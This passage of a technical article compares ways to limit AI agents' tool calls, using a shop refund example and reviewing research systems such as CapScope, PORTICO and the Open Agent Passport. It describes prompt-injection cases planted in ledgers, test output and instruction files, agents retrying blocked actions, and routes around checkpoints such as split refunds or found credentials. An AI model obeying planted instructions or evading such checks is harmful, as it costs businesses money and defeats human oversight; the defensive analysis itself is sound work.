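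The gateway also doesn't compare the amount in a call with the ceiling. It checks the tool's name and stores a digital fingerprint of the arguments in the receipt, so it would allow a refund of either $80 or $8,000 if the list includes `refund_order`. To prevent replays, another rule requires the gateway to reject any envelope it has already seen in the same session, which, taken literally, would block the agent's second call.

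The draft doesn't report a trial, which would probably have exposed these problems quickly. It was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, and Michalak let it expire in October 2026.

Kadaboina's Anumati is about the conditions attached to a permitted call, such as whether the agent may keep or share the results. The service publishes its terms as separate clauses. Before its first call, the agent returns a record of whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes any of them. Before each later call, the agent writes down which clause it considered, what it decided and why.

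Here, the service that receives a call must reject it if the agent disputed or didn't understand a clause that governs the call. In what Kadaboina calls delegated mode, the service also evaluates each of the agent's later records, and the agent has to wait for permission. In local mode, the agent decides for itself whether to proceed, and the service only files the record.

Kadaboina checked a formal model of the design by computer, with up to three versions of the terms, and found no violation of nine required properties, including that no call happens without a consent record. In a demonstration with two agents, the design stopped a call for behavioral profiling and let through a call for statistical analysis. The calling agent had supplied both purposes itself, so an agent that profiled customers but gave its purpose as "statistical analysis" would presumably have been let through.

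The main untested assumption is that agents report in good faith. Kadaboina leaves a full study of attacks to later work. He argues, plausibly, that a false record would at least make bad faith easier to establish in a dispute. But the records prove only that the agent wrote down a reason, so his claim that they prove compliance goes too far. The MCP version also needs an update, because it puts the terms in the server's reply to the opening handshake, which MCP no longer has.

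Lee and Lee, of Korea Trade Network, start from contracts between companies. In the data-sharing networks they study, two companies negotiate a machine-readable agreement, and a program called a connector can block a transfer that the agreement doesn't allow. The agreement may also impose duties, such as removing the names of the trading parties from a certificate of origin. The connector doesn't edit documents, so the companies have to carry out those duties themselves.

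Lee and Lee turn such a duty into a constraint at a gateway between the agent and its tools. When the agent asks for a certificate, the gateway deletes the protected fields before the reply reaches the model. In 105 test cases, when the only safeguard was an instruction to the model, protected values got through every time. With the gateway, they never did. Tests with nine model configurations gave the same result, and the models completed ordinary tasks equally often with and without the gateway.

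Lee and Lee acknowledge that the comparison with instructions was one-sided, because instructions alone could not delete the names, so the names were bound to arrive. But instructions were a poor safeguard even for the model's final answer. In a separate test with 895 adversarial requests, models revealed a protected value 52 times, and in 27 of those cases they quoted the value while refusing to reveal it.

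The gateway failed on harder documents, where the protected value appeared in free text or elsewhere outside the named fields. The value got through in all seven cases that the test could measure. Lee and Lee used a single tool and did not test whether an agent could reach a forbidden result by combining permitted calls, though they expect it could.

They did show that the constraint can come from a negotiated contract. The connector's standard vocabulary had no term for deleting a class of fields, so they added one, which took 18 new lines in existing files and two short new files. The duty remained intact through a negotiation between two test connectors, and the gateway then enforced it with the same results.

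Their work also casts doubt on how much a person learns from reviewing a stable agreement. The agreement protects classes of fields, and a separate list assigns each field to a class. Somebody can move the recipient's name from the "identity" class to the "public" class without changing a word of the agreement. In a simulation covering 344,512 possible requests, that edit allowed 80 requests that the agreement had blocked. A checker that compared the old and new policy text missed all six edits of this kind.

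Lee and Lee would send every such edit to human reviewers, but they haven't tested whether reviewers would notice the problem. The shop's refund scope has the same weakness. If somebody changes the rule behind it from $100 to $1,000, the wording of the permission the manager approved stays the same.

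## The second view: check every call between the agent and the tool

On the second view, the manager still sets limits, but a program checks each call against those limits just before the call goes out. The shop could run this check in the harness, the part of the host application that runs the model and carries out its requests. It could also use a gateway, a separate program between the host and the servers. Either can block a refund call that the model has already generated.

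Because the harness has the whole conversation, it can compare a call with the task. If the task began with a message about order 1042 and the model then requests a refund on another customer's order, the harness can block the call, even though the refund scope covers both orders.

The harness also has a record of earlier calls. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. At first, the agent may also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness withdraws all access to the processor before passing the report to the model. One ledger contains a planted note telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses the call, which it would have allowed before the report arrived. The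 agent cannot regain access during that task. This is a reference design, not tested in a trial, and its publisher, Cloudflare, sells gateways and network controls.

A gateway can apply one rule to dozens of servers, including servers whose code the shop can't change. The rule also holds however the model behaves, because the gateway checks each request after the model makes it. An instruction in the prompt never to refund more than $100 works only if the model follows it. Silverlock doesn't count such an instruction as a boundary, because someone can talk their way past it.

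### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

Most experiments on checkpoints have used coding agents. A developer might ask an agent to fix some failing tests, and the agent might split the work between a runner that runs the tests and a patcher that edits the code. An attacker plants a message in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and that the new one should be written to `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows the new key, so any agent that follows the instruction opens a back door. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't catch this, because the developer asked the agent to edit source files.

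*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which gives each helper its own permissions and stores them in the harness, out of the model's reach. A permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a condition on the arguments. When an agent proposes a tool call, the harness looks through that agent's permissions for one whose effect type matches the tool and whose condition is true of the arguments. If none matches, it refuses the call.

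For reading and writing, the condition is that the file lies in a given folder. Suppose the patcher may write in `src/`, while the runner may read `tests/` and run `pytest`, a program that runs tests:

| Agent | Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patcher | Write `src/auth/keys.py` | Runs | The file is in `src/` |
| Patcher | Write `src/../deploy/prod.yaml` | Refused | The path leads to `deploy/prod.yaml` |
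| Runner | Run `pytest tests/test_auth.py` | Runs | The command starts with `pytest` |
| Runner | Run `pytest && curl example.com` | Refused | The second command has no permission |
| Runner | Write `src/auth/keys.py` | Refused | The runner has no write permission |

The second row shows why the harness can't just compare text. The path begins with `src/`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the harness works out the real location before it checks. The last row is the attack, in which the runner has read the planted message but can't write anything.

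Bouras and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, but the model never holds a capability token. It only names a file, and the harness looks up whether that agent may access it.

Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling. When the lead agent hands work to a helper, it proposes the helper's permissions, and the harness keeps only those that fall within the ceiling. A permission (*e*, *φ′*) falls within (*e*, *φ*) if every set of arguments that satisfies *φ′* also satisfies *φ*. Planted text can influence what the lead agent proposes, but it can't raise the ceiling.

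The check is weakest on shell commands. The harness always allows commands that only read, such as `grep`, and it removes redirections, which send a command's output to a file, before it checks the command. As described, it would let the runner use `grep` to copy the attacker's key from a test file and redirect it into `src/auth/keys.py`. Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox to handle redirections and whatever the project's own code does when `pytest` runs it.

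They tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. They hid an instruction in one of five places (the project's README, an instruction file for agents, a skill file, a code comment or the test output) and ran each combination of repair and hiding place three times under each of four policies, for 300 runs. Each hidden instruction was to take a plausible action that the repair didn't need, and they counted an attack as successful if the action left a trace on the disk.

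| Policy | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference. The last two rows are the most useful to compare, because both policies came from the task before any agent read the planted text. Giving each agent its own share of the permissions was associated with 30 fewer successful attacks and no fewer repairs.

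CapScope did not improve the model's own judgment. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and in most of those it tried again after a refusal, which helps explain the longer times. All three successful attacks came through the instruction file for agents. CapScope directly caused two of the seven failed repairs, because its initial prediction left out a permission the patcher needed. The test covered only one model and five tiny projects, so the exact rates won't carry over to other settings, but the gap is large enough that the direction of the effect probably will.

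A shop could divide the work the same way. One agent would read customers' messages and attachments but could only look up orders. Another would hold a refund permission limited to order 1042 and a maximum of $100, and would never open an attachment.

### PORTICO: permissions that end with a stage of the task

CapScope fixes each helper's permissions for as long as the helper runs. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is about permissions that were justified for one stage of a task and stay in force afterwards. The shop has this problem with MCP's step-up, because the agent keeps its refund scope after the refund.

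PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's system, works from a contract that somebody writes for each task. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later and which events end a grant. In the main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file, `src/api.py`, to another, `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the test program.
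2. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing that file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file by passing the handles back.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles.
5. The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

These handles are closer to capability tokens than the shopping-basket handle was, because each one carries permission for a particular file and effect while it is live. The agent can't extend a grant by saying it still needs the file, or end one by saying it has finished. PORTICO acts only on events from trusted software or people, such as the result of a test PORTICO ran.

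The main experiments used one open-weight coding model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and ran each task five times. Three kinds of task compared PORTICO with ordinary arrangements and with a version of itself that never grants anything extra:

| Measure | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effects, tempting files in reach | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
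| Forbidden effects, misleading context | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, temporary access needed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |

The zeros show only that PORTICO followed its contracts, because the same contract determined what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden. A bad contract would have scored just as well. The bottom row is more informative. Temporary grants let the agent do most of the work that a narrow fixed permission had blocked, but it still completed only 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist.

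To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never canceled them. Both systems completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, the comparison system allowed it all ten times and PORTICO never did. That result follows almost directly from the design. A smaller test is better evidence of the danger. After a grant had ended, the model was given planted text with instructions to use it again for a file change, a change to the version history or a network request. Under the comparison system, the harmful action went through in all six cases.

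Withdrawing access can keep an agent from finishing its task. In a supplementary set of 42 runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 tasks, while a system that kept its grants completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some models didn't request it again. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write, which would matter a lot to a shop with fifty kinds of support request.

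### The Open Agent Passport

A shop that only wants to enforce its $100 limit needs something simpler. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for holding each call until a policy check has run. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. A separate policy contains the rules for one kind of operation.

The program first checks that the passport is active and includes refunds. The published refund policy then requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies the call if the amount exceeds the passport's limit for one transaction, or if the currency or reason isn't on the allowed list. The call is also denied if the program can't find a policy or the checking service is down. The rules use only comparisons and list lookups, not a language model, so the same call always gets the same answer. A check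 took a median of 53 milliseconds on the cloud service, excluding network time.

The test was a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, with a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

This shows that the model was easy to persuade and that persuading it had no effect on the policy's decisions, but not how well the policy separates good transfers from bad ones. Uchibeke describes the hardest level as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would block every transfer, including legitimate ones, but writes elsewhere in the paper that this level allowed transfers to approved recipients. The contest had no honest customers, so there is no count of wrongly refused payments. Participants also chose their own levels. Uchibeke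 disclosed having founded the company that develops and runs the tested software.

Each rule also applies to one call at a time and can't use outside data. The sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the rules can't add up a day's payments. An agent could get around a $100 limit with ten refunds of $90. Uchibeke acknowledges the problem and has drafted running totals for the next version.

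### What a gateway can read from the headers

A gateway used to have to open the body of every MCP message to find out what it was for. Since July 2026, web requests repeat some of this in HTTP headers, the labels that network equipment reads first. The refund call now arrives with an `Mcp-Name` header set to `refund_order` and an `Mcp-Method` header set to `tools/call`, along with a header that gives the protocol version.

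According to InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026), gateways can route, throttle and meter agent traffic with the same tools they use for any other web service. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a benefit of making every request self-describing. The shop's gateway could cap `refund_order` at 20 calls an hour or block it overnight.

The two MCP headers name the operation and the tool, so the gateway can't tell an $8 refund from an $800 one. A server can ask clients to copy some arguments into other headers, but Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* allows this only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. If the shop's tool takes the amount as a decimal number and marks it for copying, clients must drop the tool from their lists, so the shop would have to state the amount in cents.

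Even then, the client writes the header, and a dishonest one could put 8,000 cents there and 80,000 in the body. The server must compare the two and reject a mismatch. SEP-2243, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers, warns against trusting them for security decisions. It advises gateways that enforce policy to reject older protocol versions, which don't require the comparison. A gateway can still open the body and read the amount. Servers that run as local processes don't use HTTP, so their calls have no headers and usually don't pass through a network gateway.

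Checking one call at a time also misses harmful combinations. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists chaining several low-risk tools among MCP's risks and proposes an extended protocol in which each operation carries a record of identity, delegation and risk. Without a record like this, a gateway has to reconstruct the task from traffic, while the harness already has it.

### A person as the checkpoint

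A confirmation prompt is also a checkpoint, where a person applies the rule. People can notice things nobody wrote a rule for, such as a refund request that looks like a scam, but only if they read what they are approving.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, which would include a refund through MCP.

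Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were almost as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant). Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without reading them, so approval prompts may get the least attention when the agent can do the most.

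Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People with complicated setups may both hear of more incidents and approve more without close review, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

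The developers weren't a representative sample, and they reported their own habits. "Without close review" also covers some sensible behavior, such as approving a familiar web search at a glance. Still, people seldom exaggerate their carelessness, so the figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, less often approved four of the more dangerous types of action without checking them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people check better when a prompt gives them something specific to check. The manager can verify more if the prompt is "Refund $80 of the $80 paid on order 1042?" than if it is "Allow `refund_order`?", although the details may be out of date by the time she answers.

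Silverlock would keep prompts for a few high-risk actions and for changes to the limits themselves, and let software decide the rest. Another language model may not always make those decisions reliably. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

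### The $80 refund at the checkpoint

On the shop's order 1042, a checkpoint can read the amount in the call and refuse anything over $100, and it can tie the refund to the customer whose message began the task. If it keeps a running total, it can stop the ten refunds of $90. It can also flag a call that repeats an earlier one, although it may not be able to tell whether the first call took effect.

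But the checkpoint would let the $80 refund through after the colleague had refunded $50. Its running total includes only refunds that pass through it, and the colleague issued that refund directly in the order system.

The shop could have the checkpoint look up the balance before it forwards each refund. This would narrow the time-of-check to time-of-use gap but not close it. The checkpoint would also need its own copy of the order system's rules on shipping costs, partial returns and anything else that determines how much is refundable, and someone would have to update that copy whenever the rules changed.

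### Ways around the checkpoint

A checkpoint can refuse only the calls that reach it. An agent that can run commands, or a program it starts, might contact the order system directly with a password found in a configuration file. CapScope and PORTICO exclude such routes from their guarantees, and the Open Agent Passport assumes that the agent's software calls the check every time.

The usual reply is to make the credentials useless outside the harness. In Silverlock's design, the agent's token expires when the task ends and works only with a secret key that the harness holds and the model never receives. If an agent finds the token and sends it from a script, the request fails because the script can't use the key to produce the required proof. A second control on the network blocks connections to destinations that the task doesn't need, which limits what the agent can reach if the harness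 has a bug.

This defends well against a leaked token, but the standard that binds a token to a key covers only the request's web address and type, not its arguments. The harness therefore has to send exactly the request it checked, or an approved refund of $80 could go out as $800. The harness and the network control also get their policy from the same source, so a mistake there affects both.

The reply also requires the order system to reject refunds that arrive with any other credential. The shop can enforce this for its agents by finding and canceling every old password and key that still works, but it can't enforce it for everyone, because employees like the colleague who refunded $50 issue refunds as part of their job.

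## The third view: the system that owns the data decides at execution

The colleague who refunded $50 bypassed the agent's checkpoint but not the order system, because every refund changes the order system's records. The third view is that the order system should therefore make the final decision on each refund, at the moment it changes those records. The manager can still set limits and a gateway can still reject calls earlier, but neither one's approval is final.

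Only the order system has the current balance and the rules for how much of it the shop will refund. It also has callers that the agent's developers never deal with, such as the support team's screens, a nightly accounting script and whatever agent the shop buys next year. A check in the order system covers all current and future callers, whereas a check in one agent's harness covers only that agent.

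### The end-to-end argument

The general form of this reasoning comes from computer networking. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) discuss where to put a function in a layered system. They argue that if only the programs at the two ends can do a job completely, the network between them can't do it for them, and trying to do it there is worthwhile only to improve performance.

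"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. A faulty disk, a memory error, a bug in the copying program or a network error could damage the file. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors. The receiving program would still have to read the finished copy back from its disk and compare its checksum with the original's, and that comparison catches network errors too.

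A network at MIT verified a checksum each time data traveled from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once per million bytes while it copied data between its own buffers, where no checksum applied. Over time, this corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

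Like those checksums, a gateway can correctly approve an $80 refund at the step it covers, and the refund can still go wrong at a later step.

Saltzer and colleagues give two more examples that apply to agents almost unchanged. A network can confirm that a message arrived, but the sender needs to know whether the receiving program acted on it, and only that program can report this. A network can also discard duplicate packets that it created itself. But if a program gives up waiting and resends its request, the network treats the two requests as separate messages and cannot detect that the second is a repeat.

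Earlier checks are still useful under this argument. A gateway that turns away $800 requests saves the order system some work. Some checks also provide protection that the receiving end can't. Saltzer and colleagues mention encrypting all traffic inside the network, so that a misbehaving program can't leak data. Similarly, a harness can stop an agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger, which the order system can't do because it isn't involved in sending the email.

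Helland (2005), in *Data on the Outside versus Data on the Inside*, applies similar thinking to time by separating the data a service keeps to itself from the data services exchange. Inside the order system, the database can lock an order while a program works on it, so the program can rely on the balance not changing. Once the system sends the balance in a message, the lock is gone and the balance may be out of date before anyone reads it. Helland compares splitting one large system into services to moving from Newton's physics to Einstein's, because information from one service always reaches another with a delay.

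The agent's $80 is old data, and so is a balance that a gateway fetched a moment ago. The agent's request is therefore a proposal, which the order system has to check against current data.

### The procedure

To make that comparison, the order system needs two things that the refund call in the earlier examples lacked: an idempotency key and the order's version number when the agent saw it. An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended action, which lets a service recognize a repeat. Suppose the order system adds one to the version number whenever a payment or refund changes the order.

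```text
refund(request):
  caller = authenticate(request.token)                # or 401

  begin transaction
    authorize(caller, "refund", request.order_id)     # or 403

    content = fingerprint(request.order_id,
                          request.amount, request.version)
    earlier = find_or_reserve(caller, request.key, content)
    if earlier exists:
      if earlier.content != content:
        stop with key_conflict                        # 409
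      return earlier.result

    order = load_and_lock(request.order_id)
    left = order.paid - order.refunded
    if request.amount <= 0 or request.amount > left:
      stop with amount_not_refundable                 # 422
    if request.version != order.version:
      stop with order_changed                         # 412

    order.refunded += request.amount
    order.version += 1
    result = accepted(new refund ID, order.version)
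    save order, payment instruction,
         and result under (caller, request.key)
  commit

  return result
```

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. If the procedure stops partway, the database undoes everything since `begin transaction`, including the reserved key.

The authorization step has to check the particular caller, operation and order, so a refund scope alone isn't enough. The order system might also require that order 1042 belong to the customer whose case the agent is handling.

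The reservation handles two copies of one request that arrive at the same time. The database allows only one record for each combination of caller and key, so the second copy waits until the first finishes and then gets the first one's result.

### Why the steps come in this order

**The system authenticates the caller before looking up the key** because a key has meaning only for the caller that created it. Two agents might both choose `refund-1042-a`. If the order system kept one list of keys for all callers, the second agent could receive the result of the first agent's refund.

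**Authorization also comes before the key lookup.** Suppose a refund goes through, the reply gets lost, and the manager withdraws the agent's access before the agent retries. If the order system looked up the key first, it would send the stored result, possibly with the customer's details, to a caller that no longer has a right to it. Checking authorization first makes the system refuse the retry instead. No second refund happens either way, but the refused agent might conclude that the first one failed. The system should therefore report only that the caller lacks access, and somebody who still has access should look up the order.

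**The key lookup comes before the balance and version tests.** After a successful $30 refund, the order has nothing left to refund and a new version number. A retry that reached the balance test would get "nothing left to refund", and one that reached the version test would get "the order has changed". Both answers would be true, but the agent would probably tell the customer that her refund hadn't worked. Because the key lookup runs first, the retry gets the original success result instead.

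The order system compares the content because a language model may paraphrase its arguments when it retries, as Munjal warns in the 2026 talk *Why MCP actions aren't as safe as you think*. Without this check, if the agent reused the key from a $20 refund for a $30 one, the stored result would wrongly suggest that the $30 refund went through. However, the fingerprint should leave out free text, such as a note to the customer, so that a harmless change of wording doesn't cause a conflict.

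The balance test comes before the version test only because its answer, "Only $30 is left", is more useful to the agent than "something has changed".

Finally, the refund and the key's result have to be saved in one transaction. If the order system saved the refund first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would pay the customer again. If it saved the key first and crashed before saving the refund, a retry could report a refund that never happened. Munjal also recommends a single transaction, although the sample code on the slide makes two separate writes and would fail in this way if it crashed between them.

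### The refund on order 1042

When the agent looked up order 1042, it was at version 7, with $80 paid and nothing refunded. The colleague's $50 refund moved it to version 8. The agent then sends its $80 request:

| Request | Key | Version the agent saw | Order at execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds $80 | A | 7 | $30 left, version 8 | Refused, only $30 is left |
| Agent refunds $30 | B | 8 | $30 left, version 8 | Accepted, version is now 9 |
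| Second agent refunds $30 | C | 8 | Nothing left, version 9 | Refused, nothing is left |
| First agent repeats its $30 request | B | 8 | Not loaded | Original acceptance returned |

The second and third requests can arrive at the same instant. They have different keys, so the order system treats them as separate refunds, and both pass authorization. Both then try to lock the order. One succeeds, while the other waits a few milliseconds and then loads an order with nothing left to refund. Without the lock, both could load the $30 balance before either changed it. Both refunds would then go through, and the customer would receive $110 back on an $80 purchase.

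A database can also combine the test and the change in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 30, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 1042
  AND version = 8
  AND paid - refunded >= 30;
```

The database then returns the number of rows it changed. This is one for the first request and zero for the second, so the second request didn't produce a refund.

The balance test would have been enough here, but it can miss a duplicate refund. Suppose the order was for a $30 lamp and a $50 chair, and the lamp arrived broken. The agent decides to refund the lamp, but a colleague refunds it first. With only the balance test, the shop would refund the lamp twice, because the remaining $50 covers the agent's $30 request. The version test blocks the request because the agent made its decision before the colleague's refund.

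A refusal should give the agent enough information to choose its next step. For the $80 request, the order system could return this:

```json
{
  "error": "amount_not_refundable",
  "refund_made": false,
  "requested": 80,
  "refundable": 30,
  "order_version": 8,
  "next_step": "review_order"
}
```

None of these tests can establish whether the customer asked for a refund in the first place.

### Conditional writes

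HTTP, the protocol behind the web, has a version test built in. When a client reads an order, the server can include an `ETag` header, which is a label for the current version. The client repeats that label in an `If-Match` header when it requests a change:

```http
POST /orders/1042 HTTP/1.1
If-Match: "8"
Idempotency-Key: B
```

The server makes the change only if the label still matches. Three status codes matter here:

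| Code | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 409 Conflict | The request conflicts with the current state | Read the specific reason before doing anything |
| 412 Precondition Failed | The label in `If-Match` is out of date | Read the order again and reconsider the refund |
| 428 Precondition Required | The server requires a label and the request has none | Look up the order, then decide and send the label |

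The last code matters because clients can leave out `If-Match`. If a server accepts changes without it, clients that send the header are protected only from each other, and a script that omits it can still overwrite anyone's work.

Some web frameworks test `If-Match` before the program's own code runs. A successful refund changes the version, so a retry would then get a 412 before the key lookup could happen. The shop has to make sure the key lookup comes first.

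In MCP, every tool call to a server goes to the same web address, so an `If-Match` header on that request can't refer to order 1042. The version has to be one of the tool's arguments, which the MCP server can then copy into the header when it calls the order system. If the MCP server instead looked up the latest version itself just before writing, the test would pass almost every time, because it would detect only changes made in the last few milliseconds and miss those made in the minutes since the model read the order.

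Versions can also catch repeated requests. Saltzer and colleagues describe SWALLOW, a distributed storage system whose network layer didn't filter out duplicate messages because the system could detect a duplicate write from the object's name and version. Checking the version would also have prevented a double refund on order 1042. But the response to the retry would only have said that the order had changed, so the agent still needs the key to learn that its own refund went through.

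### Money that leaves through another system

The order system refunds the customer by sending an instruction to a payment provider, which has its own database, so the shop's transaction can't cover both databases. If the order system calls the provider first and then crashes, the money has been sent but the shop has no record of it. If it saves the refund first and then crashes, the customer may never get the money.

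The usual solution is an outbox, a table of messages that the system still has to send:

1. In the transaction that changes order 1042, the order system adds a row to the outbox: pay $30, with payment key `R-77`.
2. After the transaction commits, a separate program reads the row and calls the provider with that key.
3. The provider makes the payment, and the program marks the row as done.
4. If the program crashes before it marks the row, it sends the same instruction again after restarting. The provider finds `R-77` in its records and returns the first result.

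The program has to use the same payment key for every attempt at a given refund. The provider also has to support keys and keep them for as long as the program might retry. Otherwise the outbox guarantees that the instruction goes out, but the customer could be paid more than once.

Emails and other side effects belong in the outbox too. In Munjal's example, an agent retried an update to a support ticket three times during an unreliable software deployment. The ticket ended up correct, but the people following it got three emails, and the deadline for resolving it restarted twice. With an outbox and a key, the retries would have found the first update and added no more messages.

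Sometimes the provider refuses the payment, for example because the customer has closed her account. The order system has already committed the refund and can't roll it back, so it has to compensate with a new change. It restores $30 to the refundable balance, marks the refund as failed and alerts the support team. This doesn't undo everything. The customer may already have an email promising the money, and a colleague may have turned down another request because the balance was zero.

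The order system should restore the balance only when the provider has definitely refused the payment. A timeout leaves the outcome unknown. If the order system restores the balance and the original payment then goes through, another agent can refund the same $30 again. After a timeout, the system should look up the payment by its key, or resend the same instruction, until it gets a definite answer.

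For the same reason, the order system should first tell the agent that it has accepted the refund request, not that it has paid the refund. The agent can later use the refund ID to find out what happened.

### Salesforce's hosted servers

Some large platforms already leave part of the decision to the system that owns the data. Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep customer records, runs MCP servers for its customers. According to Salesforce's *General Best Practices*, every tool call runs with the permissions of the user who authorized the connection. The same record, field and sharing rules apply as in Salesforce's own interface. An employee who can't see a customer's credit limit in Salesforce therefore can't get it through an agent, however the agent words its request.

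Salesforce advises against building a custom layer around its standard APIs, because this would bypass the platform's security controls. The advice favors Salesforce's own product, and the risk depends on how the custom layer logs in. The risk is clearest when the layer uses one account with broad permissions for everybody, because Salesforce then cannot distinguish one employee's requests from another's.

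Salesforce also warns developers not to turn every internal function into a separate tool. Such functions often work only in a fixed sequence that the agent hasn't been given. This advice also helps enforcement, so a shop should offer one `refund_order` operation that applies all its rules, rather than separate tools to read and overwrite the balance.

Checking the user's permissions is only the authorization step of the procedure, though. The agent and the colleague both had permission to refund order 1042, so this step would have let the $80 request through. An agent also inherits all of its user's permissions, which may be far more than the task needs.

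### Protocols for agents that shop

Commerce protocols go further, because a merchant can't let an outside agent set prices. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes an open standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created for agents that make purchases. (It is unrelated to the Agent Client Protocol for code editors.) OpenAI first built it around purchases inside ChatGPT but narrowed its focus to product discovery in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work*.

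In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* reference (December 2025 version), the agent opens a checkout by sending product IDs and quantities. The merchant's system calculates the prices, tax and shipping, and returns the checkout's current state after every call. If a web page tricks the model into believing that a $500 camera costs $5, the agent can't submit that price because the request has no field for it.

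The merchant's system can also refuse at the last moment. It returns a 422 if, for instance, an item is out of stock, and a 409 if the checkout is already complete or canceled. But the final request doesn't include the total that the buyer saw. If the shipping cost rises just before the agent completes the purchase, the request gives the merchant nothing to compare the new total with, unless the payment token limits the amount.

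The reference lists the idempotency key as optional, but OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* has merchants test their systems with repeated requests. Two identical requests with the same key must produce the same result, and a request with the same key but different parameters must get a 409 error.

The Universal Commerce Protocol, developed by Google, Shopify and several large retailers, has more detailed rules about execution. Under the August 2026 version of its *Checkout Capability*, the business sets the status of each checkout and must apply its policies at checkout, using the actual transaction data. For example, if an agent states that the buyer is a student, the business may show a discounted price immediately, but it must not complete the sale until it has verified the claim or the agent has withdrawn it.

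The protocol also has something close to a version test for units of sale. In one example, an agent with old data orders 2.75 pounds of fasteners from a supplier that now sells them by the kilogram. If the agent includes the unit it assumes, the supplier must compare it with the real one. If they differ, the supplier either converts the order to 1.25 kilograms and shows a warning, or refuses the change. It must not silently treat 2.75 pounds as 2.75 kilograms. But the agent may leave the unit out, in which case the supplier can't make this check.

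A draft of the next version lets a business announce some rules before the agent's next request, for example that the quantity of one item in the basket must be exactly 100. The agent can check its request against these rules to avoid a refusal, but this check is advisory and the business's own evaluation is authoritative. Under the draft, businesses shouldn't announce a rule that may change before the next request unless they can still honor it, and they still decide on stock, fraud and payment at execution. In effect, the Universal Commerce Protocol follows the first view or the third depending on how quickly a fact can change.

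If the reply to a final purchase request gets lost, the agent should first read the checkout's current state. It may resend the request only if the state doesn't show whether the purchase went through, and the resent request must be identical and use the same key. A new purchase attempt needs a new key, even if its contents are the same.

When a sender signs a request that changes something, Universal Commerce Protocol's *Message Signatures* requires the signature to cover the key and a digest of the request's content. Nobody between the sender and the merchant can then change an $80 request into an $800 one without invalidating the signature, a protection that binding a token to a secret key doesn't provide. The signature doesn't help if the sender signs the wrong amount.

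Companies that use the protocol describe dividing responsibility in a similar way. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* requires the key when an agent completes or cancels a checkout. Amazon tells merchants who sell through its Alexa+ assistant that their own systems are the authority on carts, prices, tax, stock and delivery. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* keeps the merchant as the merchant of record, the party legally responsible for the sale.

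These designs don't necessarily show that the engineering argument is strong, because a merchant that has to honor the sale would want control over its prices either way. The documents also don't report how many bad purchases the checks have stopped. They do show that competing companies found the design practical enough to build into products.

### Costs and older systems

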